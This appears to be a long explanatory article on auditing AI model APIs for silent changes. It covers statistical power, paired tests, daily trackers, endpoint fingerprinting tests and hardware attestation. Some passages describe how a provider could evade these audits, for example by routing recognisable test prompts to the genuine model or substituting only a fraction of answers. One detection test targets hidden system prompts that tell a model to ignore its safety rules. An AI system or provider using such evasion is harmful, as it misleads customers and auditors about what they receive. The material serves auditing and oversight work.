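Investigators must not choose a prompt using the tasks that decide the final score. An investigator who tries 30 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result will have picked a prompt that happened to suit those questions. The international network suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the rest for choosing prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30%, kept unseen until then, for the final test. Those proportions are only a starting point, since a large collection needs a smaller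 share for tuning. Investigators should make the same number of attempts to find a prompt for each version, or the version with more attempts will have an advantage.

### Control tasks

A control task is one on which the model's score should stay about the same if the suspected explanation is right. If the suspicion is that a developer limited a model's help with virology, the controls might be questions about plant biology and geology. Suppose the virology score falls from 80% to 65%. That drop alone doesn't show whether the loss is specific to virology, so testers also compare the control scores. If the control score falls only from 80% to 78%, most of the loss is specific to virology. If it also falls to 65%, the cause is probably something broader, such as a fault in the harness or less thinking time.

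Controls work best when they resemble the main task in difficulty, length and answer format. Very easy questions make poor controls because the model could lose much of its ability and still get them all right. The investigator should also pick the controls before seeing any results. Otherwise it's tempting to keep the ones that held steady and find reasons to discard the rest.

Another useful control is to test one version twice, to see how much its answers vary by chance. When Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey of 1,506 questions, 2.8% of answers changed between runs of the March version of GPT-3.5, and 7.0% changed between runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, far more than chance variation would explain. The investigator can also check that the test can detect a decline by running the new version at a deliberately low reasoning effort.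 If the score barely moves on tasks that ought to need thought, the test might miss a real cut too.

### When the old version is gone

Developers eventually withdraw old snapshots. The OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation notice* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Nobody can now repeat the 2023 study through OpenAI's ordinary service.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal reasons require less. Preview models may get only about two weeks. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anyone who may need a comparison later should run it as soon as a shutdown date is announced. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models before they switch, and it may sell dedicated capacity to some customers who need a model after its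 shutdown.

After the old version is shut down, the investigator has to rely on records. Because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' responses, Narayanan and Kapoor could examine the March version's reasoning. An investigator can still give old answers to a new grader, mixed with new answers from the current version to the same prompts. The records need to include the outputs, full prompts, settings, provider and dates. A table of scores is much less useful, since nobody can use it to check whether a failed answer was wrong or only badly formatted.

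Records cover only the questions that were asked at the time, however, and a test in December can't be run under the same conditions as one in March. Investigators can partly correct for this by retesting a third model from the original test that is still available, preferably one with downloadable weights that they run on the same machine. If it scores the same as before, the tasks, grader and harness have probably not changed. If it scores five points lower, a similar fall in the suspect model is weak evidence that the model itself got worse. This check doesn't rule out a fault in the developer's own service during the original test. Published scores from other testers are a last resort, because they often come from a different harness or prompt.

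### Leaked test questions

A model's training text may include published test questions and their answers. The model can then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the newest LeetCode problems, whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022.

A leak of test problems into the training data matters most when it affects only one version. Suppose the old version solves 70 of 100 problems. The new version is weaker and would normally solve only 60, but 20 of the problems were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It solves 48 of the other 80, for a total of 68, so the test shows a drop of two points when the real drop is ten. If only the old version had memorised some of the answers, the new version would score lower even if both were equally good at problems they had never seen.

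The best protection against memorised answers is to write new tasks and keep them private until the comparison is over. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* describes a US standards agency programme based on the same principle, starting with models that handle both images and text. If an investigator has to use public questions, they can change the names and numbers and recalculate the answers. If one version does much better on the originals than on the altered copies, it has probably memorised some of the originals, and the altered copies give the fairer comparison. If the models can search the web, the test also needs to block access to the published answers, since a model can look up a solution it never saw in training.

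## Working out how many test runs are needed

Suppose an investigator tests the old and new versions of a model with identical settings, and the old version solves 80 of 100 tasks while the new one solves 75. A single unchanged model could easily produce both scores. Whether the gap points to a real loss depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts each version made, and whether both versions attempted the same tasks.

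### Why an unchanged model gets different scores

In a long task, one random choice of words early on can affect everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three downloadable models on 500 software repair tasks. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, looked in different places, and fixed the bug only in the second.

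Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory they should have been identical. Such runs usually differ because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware setups. In one example, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. One small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the setups on a short set of competition problems, but only 1 point on a set of 500 problems.

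The setups differed partly in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. On a public service, batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so a model's answer can too. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as further evidence that batch size and rounding affect answers at temperature zero.

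Rounding changes some answers but doesn't make them worse on average. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the same 25,282 questions twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. When they changed the serving software or the hardware, 2.4% to 2.8% switched. The overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain clearly worse answers from a busy service.

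Scores also vary by chance with the choice of questions. A model that would solve 80% of all possible tasks of some kind may solve 84% of one set and 76% of another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "data noise", and calls the variation from a model answering the same question differently each time "prediction noise". Only prediction noise matters when testing whether a model has changed on a fixed set of tasks, but a claim that it has got worse at programming in general has to allow for both.

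### The error in a score

The standard error estimates how far a score typically lands from its long-run average when someone repeats the test with new questions of the same kind. For a score p on n unrelated questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. About 95% of repeat tests land within about 8 points (1.96 standard errors) of the long-run average.

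If versions A and B answer different questions, their errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB).

For scores of 80% and 75% on 100 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 5.9 points. The 5-point gap is smaller than that, so it is very weak evidence of a loss.

To plan a better test, the investigator chooses a significance level and a power. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real loss of a given size, usually 80%. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so

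questions per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)) / (pA − pB)².

A fall from 80% to 75% gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions for each version.

### Giving both versions the same questions

It takes fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because a hard question is usually hard for both. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the questions on which the versions disagree. Let b be the number that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and c the number for which the reverse happened. If the model hasn't got better or worse, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

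(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When there are only a few disagreements, it's better to calculate the exact probability, as if each disagreement were a coin toss.

The same two scores can therefore be strong or weak evidence. If the new version lost 15 questions and gained 10, its score fell from 80 to 75 out of 100, but a fair coin gives at least 15 heads in 25 tosses about 21% of the time. If it lost five and gained none, its score also fell from 80 to 75, but a fair coin gives five heads in five tosses only about 3% of the time. Total scores don't show which of these happened, so the investigator needs to save the result for each question.

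The number of shared questions needed is roughly

7.84 × (share of questions on which the versions disagree) / (size of fall)².

If the versions disagree on 15% of questions, detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 470 shared questions. Detecting a fall half that size takes about four times as many.

| Fall from 80% | Different questions, number for each version | Shared questions, 15% disagreement |
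|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 120 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 470 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 11,800 |

These figures assume a test that looks for a change in either direction. Testing only for a drop, as Kübler and colleagues do, would reduce 470 to about 370. An investigator has to choose a one-sided test before seeing the results.

The share of questions on which two models disagree can only be guessed until someone runs a small pilot test. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For a model that scores 80%, this implies disagreement on about 16% of questions. Two versions of one model may disagree less. Most of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested disagreed with the originals on 3% to 13% of questions. With about 20,000 questions, they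 detected a fall of only 0.3 points in one large model's score.

They also found a way to save money by using fewer questions. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping those nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed ones. Dropping them makes sense in a test for general decline, but it's risky when someone suspects a new restriction on one subject, because the restriction may affect the questions that the model used to get right every time.

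### Related questions and repeated attempts

The formulas so far treat questions as unrelated, but many test sets contain groups of related questions, such as 15 about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the effect on real results from Anthropic's models. A reading test with 9,622 questions had only 588 passages, and its true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. The test therefore gave only as precise a result as about 1,000 unrelated questions would. A maths test with 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each, gave as precise a result as about 700 unrelated questions.

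If the groups are of similar size, the simplest remedy is to calculate the average change for each group and treat the group as one observation. In general, for groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of r,

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Repeated attempts at a question form a group too. They reduce prediction noise, but they don't add new questions. If each version makes K attempts at each question,

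standard error of the difference = √((D + (SA + SB)/K) / n),

where D measures how much the versions' true difference varies from question to question, and SA and SB measure how much each version's result varies between attempts at the same question. Miller gives an example with 198 questions. With one attempt per question, the smallest fall that the test would catch 80% of the time is 13.2 points, and ten attempts reduce it to 7.5. By the same formula, spending those attempts on ten times as many questions would reduce it to about 4.2 points. New questions are therefore the better purchase, but good ones can be hard to find. Repeats still help a great deal with a small test set, since Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons.

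Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its results varied at least as much between runs at zero. They estimate that for a typical coding setup, detecting a 2-point difference on the same 500 tasks takes about nine runs per version, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These estimates cover only prediction noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the variation in one's own setup before trusting a difference this small, because the variation depends on the model, the tasks and the conditions.

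### A public daily tracker

MarginLab, which has no ties to the large AI developers, publishes a daily test of Claude Code. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the test uses software tasks chosen to limit the risk that the model has seen the answers. It always runs the latest version of Claude Code with Anthropic's top model. The tracker therefore measures what a customer would get that day, but a drop in the score could come from either Claude Code or the model.

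MarginLab runs 50 tasks a day and combines the results into weekly and monthly scores. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change has to reach about 13.8 points in 50 tasks to count as significant, 4.8 points in 350, or 2.3 points in 1,400. The test misses a true fall of exactly the threshold size about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the fall has to be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 20 points in a day, 7 in a week and 3 in a month. The tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which may show that the model is using more resources to solve the same tasks.

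In late January 2026, while users were discussing a drop on MarginLab's tracker, a member of the Claude Code team wrote that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it on the 28th. The fault's existence doesn't show that it caused the drop. Two days of testing cover about 100 tasks, enough to reliably detect only a drop of about 14 points or more. One of the creators of SWE-bench, an earlier set of software tasks, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab had said its 50 daily tasks cost $100 to $150 through the API, so even five runs of 300 would cost at least $3,000 a day.

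More tasks don't help if none of them triggers the fault. Willison (2026) describes a bug from spring 2026 that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A tracker that starts a new session for every task would miss this bug no matter how many tasks it ran.

A smaller tracker, *Did They Nerf Claude?*, tests Claude on 50 graduate-level science questions twice a day. Its owner removed 27 results, six because they used a different number of questions and 21 because of usage limits or partial service failures. Removing incomplete runs is reasonable, but a tracker's owner should publish the rule beforehand and count the failures separately, since they may be part of what users are complaining about.

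### Monitoring without constant false alarms

If a model averages 80% on a daily test of 50 tasks, each day's score has a standard error of 5.7 points. Comparing each score with a well-measured baseline at the 5% significance level will produce about 18 false alarms a year, half of them apparent declines. Someone who posts a screenshot of the worst day can therefore make an unchanged model look much weaker.

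The formula may overstate the daily noise if the same tasks are used every day. Suppose the model always solves 35 of the 50 tasks, never solves five, and solves the other ten half the time. It averages 80%, but the standard deviation of its daily score is only 3.2 points. A tracker should estimate the daily noise from repeated runs while nothing seems to be wrong. It also needs several weeks of results for its baseline, because a lucky first week can make later weeks look like a decline.

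A stricter daily threshold reduces false alarms. On a 50-task test with an 80% baseline, an alarm set to go off at 62% or lower would give a false alarm about once in 400 days. But if the model's true score fell to 75%, the alarm would take about 35 days on average to go off.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each day, the tracker subtracts the score from the baseline, takes off a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. With a baseline of 80%, an allowance of 2.5 points and daily scores of 74%, 70%, 78% and 72%, the total goes from 3.5 to 11, then 10.5, then 16. If the alarm is set at 30, a false alarm happens roughly once every 18 months, and a lasting fall of 5 points takes about 12 days to detect.

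A tracker can also respond to an alarm by running a larger test. If each of the 18 false alarms a year leads to a fresh paired test at the 1% level, only about one false alarm every five or six years will pass it. If the paired results differ on 15% of questions, the second test needs about 700 shared questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a 5-point fall. It must not reuse the results that set off the alarm, since those were already unusually low.

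Checking the results repeatedly during an experiment makes a false alarm more likely. An investigator who checks after each fifth of the questions, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Requiring significance at the 1.6% level at each of the five checks brings the overall chance back to 5%. Testing many subjects also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unrelated subjects and no real change, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%, so the investigator should use a 0.25% level for each subject.

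Kübler and colleagues run two tests when a model is tested on several subjects. One combines the disagreements from all subjects and is better at finding a general decline. The other checks whether the largest fall in any subject is bigger than chance would produce, and is better at finding a loss in one subject. For one compressed model, the combined test found no significant decline (p = 0.21), but the largest-fall test gave p = 0.014. This could be a narrow loss or, since they tested many compressed models, a false alarm. A fresh test of that subject could show which it is.

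Statistical significance doesn't show why a model's score fell. In *i was running broken ai for 5 days*, the blogger timetobuildbob describes an alarm for a collection of AI coding tools. In its first live run, the alarm reported that Claude Opus's score had fallen by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly six standard errors. The blogger couldn't tell whether the fall came from an earlier bug, a new fault or a change in the mix of tasks. A tracker that keeps its tasks fixed can rule out a change in the mix.

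### Reporting that no change was found

"No significant difference" can mean that the model is unchanged or that the test was too small. A useful report gives the size of fall that the test could have missed. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level,

smallest detectable fall = 2.8 × standard error of the difference.

Suppose two versions answer the same 200 questions, and the new one loses 16 and gains 14. Its score has fallen by 1 point, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 7.7 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a gain of 4.4. A fair summary is that the test found no clear change, but the new version could be up to about 6 points worse on tasks like these.

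An investigator who wants to claim that there was no important loss has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then show that the data rule it out. If the limit is 3 points, the versions disagree on 15% of questions, and their true overall accuracy is the same, the investigator needs to give both versions the same set of about 1,030 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large.

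The report also needs to list the tasks the test covered, since a general test can miss a limit on one narrow skill. If none of 300 randomly chosen requests produces a particular kind of refusal, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For a service handling a million such requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 refusals daily.

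## Detecting a change behind an unchanged model name

Finding a small loss of skill can take thousands of graded answers. Checking whether an endpoint still gives the same kind of answers takes much less work, because nobody has to grade them. Since 2024, several research groups have built tests for this, and the cheapest costs about 14 cents a year to run hourly on one endpoint. An investigator can use an alarm from such a test to decide when to run a quality comparison and which dates to compare.

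### Answers as a probability distribution

A model picks its words partly at random, so each prompt has a probability distribution over possible answers. For example, a model asked for the letter A or B might pick A 60% of the time. New weights, lower numerical precision or a reworded system prompt will usually shift that figure a little, even if the A-or-B prompt has nothing to do with the reason for the change. An outsider can't see the distribution but can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times.

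Say the model answered A in 62 of 100 samples in March and in 45 of 100 in June. If nothing changed, the best estimate for both months is 107 out of 200, or 53.5%. Measured in standard errors, the gap is

z = (0.62 − 0.45) / √(0.535 × 0.465 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.4.

Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016). That is fair evidence of a change if the investigator tried only this prompt. If it was one of 20 prompts, the limit for each is 0.25%, as it is for 20 subjects, and this result doesn't meet it. The same shares in 200 samples per month would meet it (p ≈ 0.0007), but the investigator can no longer collect more samples from March.

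Practical tests combine the evidence from all prompts into one number, then use a permutation test to estimate how large that number could get by chance. The investigator pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the difference between the groups. If only five of 1,000 random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.005.

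### Comparing whole answers

Two long answers to the same prompt rarely match exactly, even when they come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore measure partial resemblance. They line up two answers and count the positions at which both have the same character. Averaged over many pairs,

distance = (match between two old answers) + (match between two new answers) − 2 × (match between an old and a new answer).

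If the model hasn't changed, the three averages differ only by chance, and the distance is close to zero. If old answers match each other at 20% of positions, new answers match each other at 22%, and old answers match new ones at 15%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.12. A permutation test then shows whether 0.12 is more than chance would produce.

The "old" answers can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date or, for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), from a copy that the investigator runs. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting lower precision and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written).

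The test can also detect further training. Gao and colleagues trained one of Meta's small open-weight Llama models on computer code, then tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on one subject can evidently alter answers on others. This makes a change easier to detect, but the altered answers don't reveal what the training was for.

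### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A dishonest host could recognise a test that sends the same prompt ten times, because few customers do that. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host and takes its prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The method works only for open-weight models, because the investigator also has to generate 100 answers to each prompt with a genuine copy of the model.

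The investigator then scores each answer by how unexpected its tokens are. At every step, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. The investigator finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 genuine ones. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts about ten answers should fall in the most unexpected tenth. If 25 do, the host is probably serving something different.

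Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test's power was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 for copies with 4-bit weights. For 8-bit copies it was 0.05 to 0.13, hardly better than the 0.05 that false alarms alone would give.

The researchers also ran the tests on live services. On one Hugging Face endpoint, the character-matching test raised an alarm every time, while the ranking test seldom did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the character-matching test raised an alarm 21% of the time.

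### Reading the probabilities directly

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. An investigator who has these can see part of the distribution without estimating it from hundreds of answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. The log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next because of rounding, so the researchers average them over several requests and calculate

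S = average over all tokens of |new average log-probability − old average log-probability|.

If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 to −0.6, −1.4 and −3.2, S is 0.2. A permutation test shows whether that exceeds the usual variation.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models to measure how small a change the method could detect. The method could detect a single step of further training on one example. It could also reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Gao and colleagues' test became reliable only when half the weights had been removed.

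The researchers then checked 189 public endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They didn't know when the endpoints had really changed, so they set a strict rule. They compared each group of 24 hourly results with the next and recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year.

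Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because about 80% of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve such models. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

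OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes under this rule. One of them was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 different configuration codes in the spring of 2026. The two studies cover different months, but the contrast suggests that many new codes have little effect on the answers.

### Prompts with nearly tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and only 23% returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone, using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response.

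The method depends on the temperature setting. A model gives each token a raw score, and for any two tokens

ratio of probabilities = e^(difference in scores / temperature).

Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.5%, a change that would take tens of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. But if one token was already well ahead, a low temperature hides the change, because the software picks the same token before and after the update.

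To find suitable prompts, the researchers send random short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. Exact ties between possible answers should be extremely rare, but rounding makes them common enough in practice. The researchers then sample each of five such prompts 50 times as a baseline, and three times at each later check. An evenly tied prompt gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. If all five prompts do this in the same check, the model has probably changed, because that would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

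The researchers found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the researchers could see wasn't the first one the model wrote.

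Both methods are cheap because they look only at the first token, but this also limits what they can detect. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without altering the first token. A cut in thinking time could go undetected for a similar reason. The letter "x" wouldn't trigger a classifier that blocks questions about viruses, so an investigator who suspects a limit on one subject needs prompts about that subject.

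### Differences between hosts of the same model

Gao and colleagues used their test in the summer of 2024 to compare 31 commercial Llama endpoints with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon, two of four at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI but did not share the research with the company before publication. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and they varied less when the same prompt was repeated. This could be because Perplexity served a different model or because a sampling setting didn't work as advertised.

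Hosts also differ in how often their service changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an endpoint 800 very short requests every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with a baseline. It combines evidence across checks using a method designed for repeated testing. In trials on the researchers' own server, the system detected a new model version, different serving software and lower precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, it found changes at nearly every check of the open-weight model Kimi K2 on DeepInfra, but found no changes in the copy run by Moonshot, the model's developer.

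Many of these differences are legitimate. A host may choose its own default temperature, discourage repeated words or add a short system prompt, and a test that compares the host with a single reference may flag any of these as a substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that tries to allow for them. It is based on the idea that a legitimate setting makes all the answers slightly more or less surprising, whereas a host that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few very surprising answers.

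The test sends 200 prompts and scores each answer with a genuine copy of the model:

score = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise,

where the surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. The investigator doesn't know the host's temperature, so the software finds the one that brings the total of the scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many are too many, the investigator runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest settings and chooses a limit that each would exceed at most 5% of the time. In one setup the limit was seven. A host that replaced 10% of its answers would return about 20 substitutes among the 200, and at least eight answers would have to score above 3 to raise an alarm.

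On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 10% substitution, the test had power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. It was weakest at detecting the previous release of the same model. When that release came from its developer's own platform and produced long answers, the test almost never detected it, even at 25% substitution. This is a serious gap, since an older release is an obvious substitute for a host to use.

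Mei and colleagues also adjusted the character-matching and ranking tests to tolerate the same honest settings, and neither could then detect 10% substitution at all. Because they adapted both tests for the comparison, this result doesn't settle how well the older methods work. It does show that the more honest variation a test has to allow for, the more dishonest variation it misses.

The right method depends mostly on whether the weights are public and what the API returns.

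| Method | What the investigator needs | Approximate cost per endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Matching whole answers | Earlier answers or open weights | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year if hourly |
| Ranking among 100 answers | Open weights | 100 requests and 10,000 answers generated locally |
| Tracking log-probabilities | Log-probabilities and earlier results | $0.14 a year if hourly |
| Nearly tied prompts | A temperature setting, a visible first token and earlier results | $2.20 a year if hourly |
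| Counting surprising answers | Open weights | Under $0.16 per audit and a few minutes on a graphics processor |

The yearly figures assume GPT-4.1 prices. Outsiders can compare the endpoint of a closed model such as Claude or GPT only with its own past behavior, so they have to start monitoring before the change.

### How a substitution can escape detection

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could avoid being caught. One way is to make only a subtle change. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either. It may give its family name correctly, but it can seldom give its size or precision, and a system prompt can instruct it to give another name.

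A provider could also avoid detection by substituting only some of the answers. When a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the character-matching test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, while sending other prompts to a cheaper one. Test prompts that look like ordinary use make this harder. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of prompts, a public one that anyone can check and a private one that changes over time. If only the private set shows a change, the provider may have adapted to the public one.

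Providers can also withhold log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues reported that four of 11 services, including Anthropic's, returned none in March 2025. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out parts of a company's secret model, so withholding them isn't evidence of cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there more expensive. The change didn't affect requests sent directly to OpenAI.

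Terms of service may also discourage outside tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine model developers and found that six had terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use.

### What an alarm means

These tests show that an endpoint's answers have changed, but not whether they got worse or why. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a set of programming tasks (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart on this measure simply because they gave different wrong answers.

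Lower precision, for example, often changes a model's answers without doing much harm. Cai and colleagues found that a large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, while an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%. A customer may still object to paying for one version and getting another, but telling whether quality has fallen requires a paired comparison on real tasks.

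The cause may also be routine maintenance. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In the hourly study, one change altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. A company that deliberately moves customers to cheaper serving could trigger the same alarm as these routine changes.

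An investigator can still compare the date of an alarm with the provider's changelog, the first complaints and the results of other tests. If complaints start in the same week as a large change, a full quality test is worth running. The change probably didn't cause complaints that started three weeks earlier. A steady result on a one-token test shouldn't end an investigation, because some losses, such as those from reduced thinking time, don't affect the first token.

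### Hardware attestation

A provider that wants to prove what it is running can use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. When the service starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the model's weights and the serving software. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the files changes. The hardware signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The customer then compares that hash with a published value. The weights can stay secret because the hash doesn't reveal them.

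This would solve two problems that outside tests can't. A provider couldn't hide a small change, because altering a single weight gives a different hash. If the sealed environment signed every answer, the signatures would also show whether the provider was sending test questions to one model and customers' questions to another. But the report covers only what the provider includes in it, so a system prompt or safety classifier that runs outside the sealed environment can change without affecting the hash.

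Cai and colleagues measured how much the system slows a model by running a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, and the delay before the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because providers have to install the system, publish the hashes and let outsiders inspect enough of the serving software to know what a hash stands for. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation gives no protection if the provider controls the whole checking system.

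Other forms of proof need the provider's cooperation too. A provider can use a cryptographic proof, which doesn't require special hardware, to show that a particular model produced an answer. But Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit based on such proofs that is meant to add little overhead for honest providers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler check that uses the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Someone who has the seed and a genuine copy of the model can repeat a request and compare the two answers token by token.

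### Referential security

Like a customer complaint, a safety test or audit result from March may not apply to the system people use in June. Before relying on a claim about an AI system, people should be able to establish whether the evaluated configuration is the one now in use. In 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis proposed the name "referential security" for this missing ability. The configuration includes the weights, system prompt, classifiers, serving software and anything else that could affect the result.

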